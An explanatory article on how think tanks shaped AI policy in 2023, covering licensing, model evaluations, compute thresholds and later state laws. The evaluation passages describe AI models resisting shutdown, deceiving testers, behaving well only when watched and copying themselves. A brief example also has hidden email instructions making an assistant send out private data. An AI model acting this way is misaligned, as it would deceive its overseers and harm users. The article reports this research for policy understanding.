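# Think tanks and AI policy in 2023: their proposals, funding and influence

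## What think tanks do, and why 2023 gave them an opening

A think tank is an organisation outside government that researches policy and tries to inform or persuade the people who make it. In 2023 governments in Washington, London and Brussels began writing rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and think tanks supplied many of the proposals, expert witnesses and seconded staff that those governments used. Some think tanks were decades old and had added AI to the many other subjects they covered, while others opened that year. They disagreed about which dangers mattered most and whether new law would help. Observers disputed whether donors had shaped the advice and whether it had changed any policy. They also disputed whether talk of future catastrophe had drawn attention away from present harms or served the interests of the largest AI companies.

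### What counts as a think tank

Scholars have never agreed on what a think tank is, and their counts vary widely with the definition they use. Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, counted only independent non-profit organisations that represent no particular interest and rely on expertise and ideas for their support. He excluded government research offices, university centres and the research arms of membership groups, and found 306 American think tanks in 1996. McGann (2005), in *Think Tanks and Policy Advice in The US*, included university centres and put the figure at well over 1,500, about half of them university-affiliated. Outside the United States, definitions may not even require independence. Stone and Ladi (2017), in *Policy Analysis & Think Tanks In Comparative Perspective*, include German party foundations, Chinese institutes inside government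 and Japan's for-profit Mitsubishi Research Institute.

Think tanks and similar organisations differ mainly in whom they answer to. A lobbying firm works for clients. The U.S. Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defined such a firm as one with at least one employee who lobbies for somebody else, and a lobbyist as a paid person who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20 per cent of the time worked for that client, over three months, on lobbying. A trade association speaks for its member companies, and a campaign group for a cause or constituency. A campaign group's influence with politicians comes from the supporters it can mobilise. Rich gives the example of AARP, the association for older Americans, which has its own policy institute but owes its influence to its millions of members. A think tank has no such bloc of voters and depends on officials believing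 its research, so an accusation that donors wrote its conclusions is especially harmful. University centres can do similar research, but Rich observes that academic careers reward contributions to scholarly debate, so their staff have less reason to seek access to politicians.

Tax law draws some of these distinctions more firmly. The think tanks in Rich's count are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, explains that these charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying and may not take part in election campaigns, while trade associations and "social welfare" organisations (a legal form that suits campaign groups) may lobby without limit. A charity can choose a numerical test, which allows it to spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 on lobbying and falling shares of the rest, up to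 a cap of $1 million a year, above which it pays tax on the excess. Fewer than 2 per cent of eligible charities have chosen this test. The others must keep lobbying to "no substantial part" of what they do, a standard with no fixed number. Under both tests, lobbying means trying to influence legislation. It generally excludes non-partisan research, testimony that a legislature has requested, and advice to an agency on matters other than legislation. A think tank can therefore spend most of its budget trying to change policy while doing very little lobbying in the legal sense. Charities must report their large donors to the tax authority, but the public generally does not see the names.

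Several of the organisations active in 2023 fit none of these categories well. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes itself as a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, so Rich would have excluded it as a university centre. But it is plainly a think tank on the wider definition, since Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* announced it as a source of analysis and advice for policymakers as well as academics. Its founding money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy also supported, moved towards lobbying. It had recently registered its first federal lobbyist, according to Matsakis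 (2023) in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

The sociologist Medvetz, in *Think Tanks and the Rise of Savvy Policy Entrepreneurs* (2012), thinks the model works because of the ambiguity. Think tanks are formally separate from universities, parties, government agencies and lobbying firms, and they do well by operating between them. He also concludes that trying to satisfy sponsors, politicians and journalists at once tends to produce simplified research. This is a general judgement about Washington and does not settle whether any particular AI paper was poor.

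### How an idea reaches an official

The routes from a think tank to a policy leave very unequal traces. In the United States:

- Published reports are open to anyone. The Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts material that an organisation distributes to the public, so no filing accompanies a report. Outsiders cannot see which officials read it.
- Testimony at an open hearing goes into the public record. A House rule, which the House Science Committee reproduces for its witnesses, requires people from outside government to list related federal grants and foreign-government payments from the previous 36 months. It does not require them to list grants from private foundations, which paid for much of the AI work. The New Republic found compliance uneven: the think tank New America called it an oversight that its head, Anne-Marie Slaughter, had not listed its past government funding.
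- Written comments answer an agency's published request for views, and agencies normally post them online. A reader can set what an organisation asked for beside what the agency later did, so this is the easiest route to trace.
- Private drafts and memos go to legislative staff, who may want a list of options, a critique of a bill or actual statutory text. The disclosure law exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information. An unrequested draft does count as a lobbying contact, but it leads to a registration only if somebody at the organisation meets the legal test of a lobbyist and the organisation's lobbying costs pass a quarterly threshold (originally $10,000, since adjusted for inflation). Even then the filing names issues and bills, not the wording that the organisation proposed.
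- Seconded fellows work inside a congressional office or an agency while an outside body pays or employs them. CSET has announced that members of its staff were serving as fellows in both the legislative and executive branches, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, another non-profit, ran a fellowship programme for technology specialists. The public can often learn that a placement exists. What the fellow drafted or advised stays inside the office.
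- Opinion polls reach politicians mostly through the press. The headline figure is public, and so is the wording of the question if the pollster releases it, which matters because small changes of wording can move the answer a good deal.
- Staff who move into government take their ideas and contacts with them. McGann counts the supply of personnel among the main functions of American think tanks, along with giving officials a berth when they are out of office. Senior appointments are public. Junior ones are harder to follow, and nobody can cleanly separate what an appointee learned at a think tank from what he or she would have thought anyway.

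Public documents therefore include think tanks' reports and comments but leave out most of their memos and much of what their fellows do. Anyone who measures influence from these documents may overrate a well-publicised paper that changed nothing, or miss a two-page note to the right staffer that changed a clause.

The European Union's Transparency Register covers think tanks as well as companies and lobbyists, but the United Kingdom's statutory lobbying register covers only consultants who lobby for clients.

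### Frontier models and the shortage of expertise

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. In 2023 the best-known example was GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March. Such a model consists of a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust over weeks or months, at great expense, until the model can predict the next word across a vast amount of text. Further training makes it an assistant that follows instructions. The same model can draft a contract, write software and explain a chemical procedure. Because developers don't program these abilities in one by one, they discover some of them only by testing the trained model. Many policy papers at the time used "foundation model" for the wider class of models that people can adapt to many tasks, and EU law came to use "general-purpose AI".

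Frontier models were hard to legislate about because much regulation applies to a particular use, such as a medical device or a loan decision, and these models have no single use. Most of the people who understood how they behaved worked for the few companies that trained them, which paid salaries that no congressional office or ministry could match. Congress had also closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

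Legislators knew they were behind on AI. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, recalls that members of Congress were ridiculed in 2018 for their misinformed questions to Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. Five years later, the Senate's majority leader, Chuck Schumer, said that ordinary committee hearings would not be enough for AI. According to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, he and three colleagues arranged three educational briefings for senators in the summer of 2023, ending with the first classified briefing on AI for the whole chamber. They then held nine closed meetings with outside experts, the AI Insight Forums. Mike Capps, a software executive who attended the seventh, told Lazzaro that the senators were well informed and that he saw around 80 congressional staffers taking notes. Capps was an invited guest and may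 have been inclined to be kind, but the note-taking is consistent with Congress learning quickly from outsiders.

The structure of American government gave think tanks a larger opening. McGann attributes the number of think tanks in the United States partly to the country's divided powers, weak party discipline and many points of access. An organisation that fails to persuade one committee can try another, or an agency, or the White House. Think tanks have access in Brussels too, where Stone and Ladi note that some, such as the Centre for European Policy Studies, keep close relations with the European Commission.

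### The calendar of 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, publishes an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. |
| 11 April | The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US government's telecommunications policy agency, requests public comment on how to hold AI systems accountable, for instance through audits. |
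| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement that places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. |
| 21 July | The White House announces voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. |
| 13 September to 6 December | US senators hold the nine AI Insight Forums. |
| 30 October | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which gives federal agencies a long list of tasks on AI. |
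| 1–2 November | The British government hosts an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. |
| 8 December | Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reach political agreement on the AI Act. |

According to Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023), the pause letter had gathered nearly 34,000 signatures by December, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and of Elon Musk. The leading laboratories continued training. The extinction statement contained no policy proposal. Officials who took either document seriously still had to decide which models a rule should cover, who should test them and what a company should have to report. These questions then came up on fixed schedules. NTIA's request had a closing date, each forum session had an agenda, and the executive order set deadlines for agencies. An organisation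 that had already worked out an answer had an advantage over one that needed six months to write it.

Most of the forums' 165 guests came from outside think tanks, though analysts from CSET and several other think tanks attended. Some of the guests' submissions are public. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, includes a text from the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded. The discussion was held in private.

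### The organisations that opened that year

The demand for answers attracted new groups. In October, Matsakis described three in Washington that had appeared within a few months of one another.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) launched in August under Daniel Colson, a 30-year-old entrepreneur who had earlier founded a cryptocurrency company. It sought political ways to avoid catastrophic risks from AI, and Colson said its main concern was the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its distinctive tool was polling, and within two months news outlets including Axios and Vox had covered its polls and research. By then AIPI also said it had met with two dozen lawmakers, and it planned to start formal lobbying. Its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

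In late September, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) began publishing on the risks of developing and deploying frontier systems. Its funding came through Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy had supported for work on AI governance. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was still hiring, and wrote in a job advertisement that it aimed to become "one of the major players influencing AI policy". Its co-founder Eric Gastfriend, who ran a telehealth company for addiction treatment, said he was funding it entirely himself.

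Matsakis placed all three close to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort, and part of which prioritizes catastrophic risk. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruist student group at Harvard. Colson had co-directed a project to start such groups at every college, though he had lately tried to distance himself from the movement after Sam Bankman-Fried, one of its biggest donors, was arrested on fraud charges. In a passage marked as her own view, Matsakis argued that groups like IAPS and AIPI belonged to one ideological tradition, whatever their differences on specifics, and that lawmakers needed to hear from people outside it. Her evidence about careers and money shows that the founders and funders moved in overlapping circles, but not how far their recommendations agreed.

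### Four positions

The proposals of 2023 fell into four broad groups. One group called for regulating the most capable models first, through licences, safety tests or reporting duties, because a failure there could kill very large numbers of people or leave humanity without control of its future. Another gave priority to present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud, and to the power of the companies that build and sell AI. A third, more sceptical group favoured relying on existing law and avoiding new controls, on the ground that premature rules would slow useful technology and protect the leading firms. The fourth called for governments to build their own capacity, at home and through international bodies, by hiring technical staff, paying for public computing power and setting up institutions able to test models.

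The four groups are better for classifying proposals than organisations. Someone who wanted licences for frontier models could also want a better-staffed government to issue them, and some organisations published work in more than one group.

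## The case for regulating the most capable models first

Most product law regulates how people use a product and penalises those who cause harm with it. Several organisations argued in 2023 that this would come too late for frontier models. A developer may not know what a new model can do until after its release, cannot reliably stop customers from misusing it, and may have no way to withdraw it once copies circulate. They concluded that rules had to apply to developers before release, and perhaps before training began. Staff at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research non-profit, co-wrote all four papers that set out the main proposals. Researchers at RAND, which had advised the US government on national security for 75 years, and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, made similar arguments, as did IAPS and the Future of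 Life Institute.

The central paper was *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023). They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples were helping a non-expert to make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks, producing disinformation tailored to each reader, and evading human control through deception. They did not think that any model then in use had crossed this line, but nobody could say which future model would, so they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might. Some of them preferred to define frontier development as work aimed at new and broad abilities, since a regulator could apply that test without first judging how dangerous a model was.

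### Why before release

Anderljung and colleagues based their case on three problems, the first of which they called the "unexpected capabilities problem". A model's average error on its training task falls smoothly as developers add computation and data, but particular skills can improve abruptly. Researchers had seen this with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. New abilities also appear after release. Users found that they could get better answers by asking a model to reason step by step, and customers can train a model further on their own data or connect it to a search engine.

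Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo had disputed the claim about abrupt skills earlier in 2023, arguing that the jumps are a "mirage" produced by the scoring. If only perfectly correct answers earn credit, a model that improves steadily will score zero for a long time and then seem to leap, whereas its score would rise gradually if near misses also counted. Anderljung and colleagues replied that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure will predict it. This reply seems good enough for regulators, because a smooth curve found afterwards can't help them decide whether to allow a release. It would be weaker if researchers learned to forecast particular abilities reliably, and Anderljung and colleagues call for more research on such forecasting.

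The "deployment safety problem" is that developers cannot yet make a model behave as intended in every situation. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading the inbox send out the user's private data. Developers cannot simply remove the dangerous skills, because the same skills often have good uses, as when a model that can write propaganda uses the same fluency to write advertising copy.

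The remaining difficulty, the "proliferation problem", is that models can be copied. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one cost vastly less, which means that far more people could misuse a model than build one. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make up the trained system. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. The paper also describes copying that was slower or less exact. An outside group took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an imitation of ChatGPT, but later work suggested that this method does not match the larger model. The paper acknowledges that its examples may not be typical and that some of the copying was harmless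 or useful.

The argument depends on the risk that a developer will miss a dangerous ability in testing and then publish the model's weights. Anyone could then keep a copy, including people no regulator can reach. A developer that instead keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet can still add a safeguard or withdraw the service. Rules about particular uses, such as policing or medical devices, would not stop criminals from misusing a published model, because those rules govern licensed users.

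### From standards to licences

Anderljung and colleagues proposed building regulation in stages, starting with safety standards. AI companies would try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups. Standards bodies would then turn the best of these practices into written requirements, with safety and ethics experts and consumer representatives taking part. Governments would pay for testing methods and encourage a market in independent auditors. Anderljung and colleagues put standards first because reliable tests for the dangers they had in mind barely existed.

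They suggested what the first standards should contain. A developer would assess each model for dangerous abilities and for controllability, and would bring in outside experts to check the work. The result would determine the release:

- A model with no sign of severe risk would need no extra restrictions.
- If the assessment was inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely for a period such as 12 months.
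- A model with some dangerous uses, such as an assistant that could help design vaccines but also predict which pathogens would escape them, could go out with safeguards such as identity checks on users.
- If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it would not release the model at all, and would consider deleting it.

After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment, perhaps every three months, to account for new ways of using the model.

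The paper's next building block was information for the government. Officials could ask companies to disclose information voluntarily, require them to report it, order audits, and protect employees who raised safety concerns. Because a government file describing the most advanced models would be worth stealing, the paper advised agencies to collect only what they clearly needed.

The last part of the proposal covered enforcement. Companies might certify their own compliance with the standards, a step the authors thought useful but insufficient. A supervisory authority could name offenders publicly, fine them or bar them from the market. The strictest option was licensing, which would require developers to get the government's permission in advance.

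A licence could be required to deploy a model or to develop one. A deployment licence would resemble the approval of medicines, where a company must show that it has done the required testing before it can sell. A development licence would apply earlier, to training. The paper gave two reasons for considering a development licence: thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies often use a new model internally before they sell it. The conditions might include strong security and a risk assessment before each large training run. American law already has similar rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens.

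The paper says licences are justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. It warns that licensing the models of 2023 could be an excessive burden, and it recommends having standards, tests and expert regulators in place before licensing begins. It also acknowledges that the whole scheme could slow useful innovation, drive companies abroad, give governments a power they might abuse, or concentrate the industry in the few firms that held licences. Critics made this last risk the centre of their case against the proposal.

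AI companies had a large part in writing the paper. Of the 24 authors, eight gave an affiliation with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft or Cohere's research arm, and a ninth contributed while a contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. People who train frontier models also know things about them that outsiders don't. But the paper warns that rules which draw on private-sector expertise may lean towards the industry, and that warning applies to the paper too.

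Licensing already had prominent supporters by then. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed it before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. CNAS (2023) published its researchers' reactions the next day, and Josh Wallin, a fellow in its defence programme, commented that the hearing had confirmed the need for a useful regulatory regime. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, said "I think we need a licensing regime" in a statement that Anderljung and colleagues quote. According to Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the CNAS researcher Paul Scharre also came to advocate licensing, while RAND's Jeff Alstott privately circulated a detailed proposal in April that he stressed was "not a RAND report". Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later included licensing in a legislative framework. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company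 Anthropic, opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners".

### Testing for dangerous abilities

Any rule based on what a model can do requires a way to test its capabilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) had set out a programme for such testing in May. It dealt with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Thirteen of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, including Clark, who favoured testing but opposed licences.

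"Model evaluation for extreme risks" separates two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful. The paper lists nine abilities to look for, including finding and exploiting software flaws, manipulating people, helping to acquire weapons and copying itself to other computers. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to use its abilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave it. The paper's working rule is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it behaves badly by itself. The developer would then need very strong evidence to the contrary before releasing it.

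Shevlane and colleagues wanted testing to start before the large model existed. A developer would test smaller experimental models to try to forecast the large model's results, then test the large model at intervals during training. If the results were worrying, it would delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a smaller model. Outside researchers and independent auditors would examine the finished model before release, and testing would continue afterwards. A little of this testing was already happening in 2023. Before the wider release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested whether the models could spread themselves. Google DeepMind was building a game in which a model tries to lead an unsuspecting person into saying a chosen word.

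The paper acknowledged several weaknesses in testing. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find the ability is much weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because better prompting may bring it out later. A model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well only then. Developers might also train models to pass, as Volkswagen had designed cars to pass emissions tests, and the scores would stop measuring risk. Testing for alignment seemed hardest, since good behaviour in a laboratory is weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations that nobody has tried.

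Research since then has not fully solved the problem. *FUSE* (2026), a paper that proposes a common testing framework, describes the closest earlier work as specific to one company, limited to one ability, or reported as separate measurements that cannot be combined into a single profile. A regulator would have trouble using such results to compare two companies' models. This is a stronger objection to licensing than to reporting, because a licensing office has to approve or refuse a model even when a result is uncertain, while a report can include the result and explain the uncertainty.

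### Customer checks and limits on releasing weights

Tests help only with models that the government knows about. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed finding the others through the companies that rent out computing power. The idea comes from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify their clients' identities. Microsoft had already suggested something similar for AI.

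Under the scheme, the government would set a threshold for the total number of operations a customer can use before the checks apply. Cloud companies bill customers by the chip-hour, so they can calculate that total from records they already have. They would verify the identities of customers above the threshold, keep records, look for fraud and report anyone who matches a government description of high risk. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold periodically, while diplomats would try to persuade other countries to adopt similar rules so that customers could not avoid the checks by renting elsewhere.

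Egan and Heim were also concerned with export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting because they thought it would cost American firms business and push China towards its own suppliers. Renting also has a security advantage over selling, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

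The checks would have been more useful for spotting an unfamiliar group that suddenly bought an enormous amount of computing power than for identifying the best-known developers, who were already known to officials. Egan and Heim accepted that the scheme would miss some models, and suggested that large technology companies might have to keep the same records for the computers they own and use themselves.

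In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) addressed what happens to a model's weights after training. Most of the authors were at GovAI or universities, and two, Michael Aird and Patrick Levermore, were at IAPS. They accepted that publishing software openly has done a great deal of good, because programmers find and fix the flaws, which usually helps defenders more than attackers. They expected the balance to be worse for very capable models. Anyone who has the weights can strip out the safeguards and train the model for new purposes. Flaws in a model also take longer to find and are harder to repair than ordinary software bugs. The developer cannot make people install a repair, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw has reason not to install it.

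They concluded that some future models would be too risky to release openly, "at least initially". They recommended that a developer first assess both what the model could do at release and what a malicious user could modify it to do. If the danger was too great, the developer could release the model in stages or give researchers supervised access, and publish the weights later if society's defences improved. Governments should be ready to enforce this through liability, fines or licences.

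Supporters of open release replied that it lets outsiders inspect models and stops a few companies from controlling the technology. Seger and colleagues agreed that it helps but thought the benefit was limited, because most outside developers cannot afford to train a leading model from scratch, and the original company can adopt improvements that others make to the open model. This is a reasonable argument about who gains commercially, but it does much less to answer the worry about inspection, because supervised access lets the developer decide which researchers may look and what they may see. Seger and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that an independent body should decide instead.

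### Matheny's testimony and the pause

Matheny made the national security case in his March testimony to the Senate, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023). He said that commercial companies, often outside the government's national security arrangements, were advancing AI faster than policy could follow. In April, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told another Senate panel that he worried most about new cyber and biological weapons for which there was no reliable defence, made with models stolen from the United States or built with American technology.

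Matheny (2023) made his most detailed proposals to the House Science Committee on 22 June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. He asked the government to ensure that American AI projects assessed risks before training a model and tested it for safety before deploying it. Companies would have to report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, such as clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The government would use its own contracts to require cloud companies to check customers who trained large models, and to require AI developers to protect their models from theft. Matheny also wanted research on controls built into chips, which could prevent anybody from training a large model without safeguards.

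Matheny presented his proposals as good for business. He argued that a serious accident could set back American AI as reactor accidents had set back nuclear power, and that safety rules had helped earlier American industries, such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, win customers' trust. Politico reported that he had recommended licensing to the committee. His written testimony does not mention licensing, though he may have recommended it in answer to a question. In September, Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six proposals that built on Matheny's testimony. The first was a requirement on large computing clusters, which Matheny had left to the last of his five points.

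The Future of Life Institute had published its own list of proposals in April, three weeks after its open letter. *Policymaking in the Pause* called for independent audits and certification, regulation of access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm that AI causes, and measures to prevent and trace model leaks. The institute wanted governments to put these measures in place during the proposed pause, but they did not depend on a pause, and they overlap heavily with the proposals from GovAI and RAND researchers.

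### Drawing the line with computation

Nearly all of these proposals need a way to decide which models to cover, preferably before they are built. Anderljung and colleagues discussed the simplest option in an appendix, which was to cover every foundation model trained with more than a fixed number of operations (single additions or multiplications), for example 10²⁶.

Anyone who knows a model's planned size can estimate the figure with a common rule: training operations are about 6 × parameters × training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word. Processing each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

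| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 500 billion (5 × 10¹¹) | 1 trillion (10¹²) |
| Training tokens | 30 trillion (3 × 10¹³) | 20 trillion (2 × 10¹³) |
| Operations (6 × parameters × tokens) | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Position against a 10²⁶ threshold | Below | Above |

The rule applies only to the larger model, even though it uses just a third more computation than the smaller one. Matheny's example threshold of 100 billion parameters would have covered both, as well as GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020 with 175 billion.

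A computation threshold is objective, and developers can tell in advance whether they will reach it because they plan and pay for the training run. It also exempts small companies and most universities. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would cost around $100 million or more at 2023 prices, so a developer that reached the threshold could presumably afford to comply.

Critics object that computation is a poor measure of danger and is becoming a worse one. Better algorithms and data let developers get the same performance from fewer operations. If new methods halved the number needed, a company could match the larger model in the table with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and escape the rule. Developers can also use computation after the main training run to improve a model's performance, either by training it further on selected tasks or by having it work through a problem at length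 each time a user asks a question. Both methods have become much more important since 2023. The second adds nothing to the training total, and Egan and Heim explicitly left it out of their scheme.

Defenders reply that the threshold was meant only to decide which models to examine more closely, and that tests would then show whether a model was dangerous. Regulators could also adjust the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it by a formula as algorithms improved, much as governments adjust sums set in law for inflation. They foresaw that someone might take an openly released model just below the threshold and train it past that point, and proposed light requirements for the open release of models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

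This reply works well for further training, because a law can count the added computation. If the developer of the smaller model in the table used another 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for training, the total would reach 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the law would cover the model. Algorithmic progress is harder to handle. Each time regulators lower the threshold, it becomes cheaper to reach, and the rule begins to cover the smaller developers it was meant to spare. The authors conceded that if millions of people could one day afford to train dangerous models, governments might do better to regulate their use and strengthen society's defences. The reply is weakest on computation the model uses while answering questions, because the amount depends on the customer and can change from one request to the next. The threshold cannot account for this computation, although testers can by giving the model plenty of computing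 time.

### What had become law by 2026

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. All providers must document their models, with some exemptions for open ones. If a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Both models in the table would be well above this threshold. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, which gives the law some of the flexibility that defenders of thresholds wanted.

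In the United States, California and New York have passed laws regulating the most capable models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, report on new models when they release them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Companies write their own frameworks, and their models do not need state approval. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

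Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled largely on the California and New York laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists a published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports and registration with state regulators among the duties. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also hire an independent auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), these audits begin in 2028 at the earliest, and neither California nor New York requires them. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and gives employees an anonymous way to report concerns.

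Three years earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had asked policymakers to mandate outside audits of both the models and the developers' risk assessments. The Illinois auditor instead checks whether the company has complied with the law, which may involve much less testing of the model itself. With no federal statute in place, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws together as essentially a national framework.

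Other proposals of 2023 made less progress. Executive Order 14110, to which RAND staff reportedly contributed, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and led the Commerce Department to propose that cloud companies check their customers. The department had not finalized that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU and state laws do not forbid developers from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, although an EU provider that does so must still test the model and reduce the risks.

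Licensing has made the least progress. The Hawley–Blumenthal framework did not become law, and neither the EU nor any of the three states requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. Registration in Illinois identifies developers to the state but does not let officials refuse a model that worries them.

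## The case for acting on present harms and corporate power

Employers, banks and governments had used software to make decisions about people for years before OpenAI released GPT-4. Several organisations argued in 2023 that policymakers should deal with these systems first. The AI Now Institute in the United States and the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain made the case at greatest length. Data & Society (a New York research institute), the Brennan Center for Justice (a law and policy institute at New York University) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights group in Washington) held broadly similar views. In outline, they argued that systems already in use hurt people, that the harm follows from who controls data and computing power, and that companies should therefore have to show that a system is safe and lawful before using it on the public.

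### Who gets hurt, and who holds the power

Some of the worst examples came from benefits offices. *PLP Briefing House of Commons AI Debate* (2023), by the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, describes a scandal that brought down the Dutch government. Officials used software to look for benefits fraud and wrongly accused thousands of people. Some families faced financial ruin, and the authorities took several thousand children into state custody. When parents challenged the accusations, officials said they could not see the inputs and so could not explain the result.

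The same briefing reports that a team at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had suspended the benefits of more than 188,000 claimants since May 2020. The team used automation, but the figure covers all its suspensions, so it doesn't show how many claimants an algorithm picked out or how many it got wrong.

The University of Florida's *Regulating AI systems* (2026) describes the history of automated decisions more favorably, as considerable progress with occasional setbacks, though it warns against ignoring that history. The essay notes that the US tax authority began choosing returns to audit by computer in 1962 and that the FICO credit score dates from 1989. Its description may be true on average, but that is little comfort to a family that a system has wrongly accused and that has no way to appeal.

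*AI Now 2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and Myers West, 2023) attributes the harm to the concentration of the industry. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West led AI Now, and several of the institute's members had advised the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Kak and Myers West argue that AI depends on resources that a handful of companies own. Firms that can watch the most people have an advantage in building consumer products, and only a few firms run the cloud computers that large models need. Start-ups rent those computers and compete to sell themselves to one of these firms. Politicians then see the firms as national assets in a race with China and hesitate to restrain them.

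Kak and Myers West use Google's Privacy Sandbox as an example of how such firms keep control. As data protection laws tightened, Google planned to end the use of cookies that let other companies track people across websites. It would still have collected data through its own services, and publishers complained that the change would strengthen its hold on advertising. The usual competition remedy would have made Google share its data more widely, reducing everyone's privacy. Kak and Myers West conclude that the law should restrict data collection, whoever does it.

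This explains well why a few companies can set the terms on which others build AI, but much less about the benefits cases. In those, a government department chose the system and claimants could not go to another department, so breaking up Google, for example, would not have helped people whose payments the DWP had stopped.

### Bans, and proof before use

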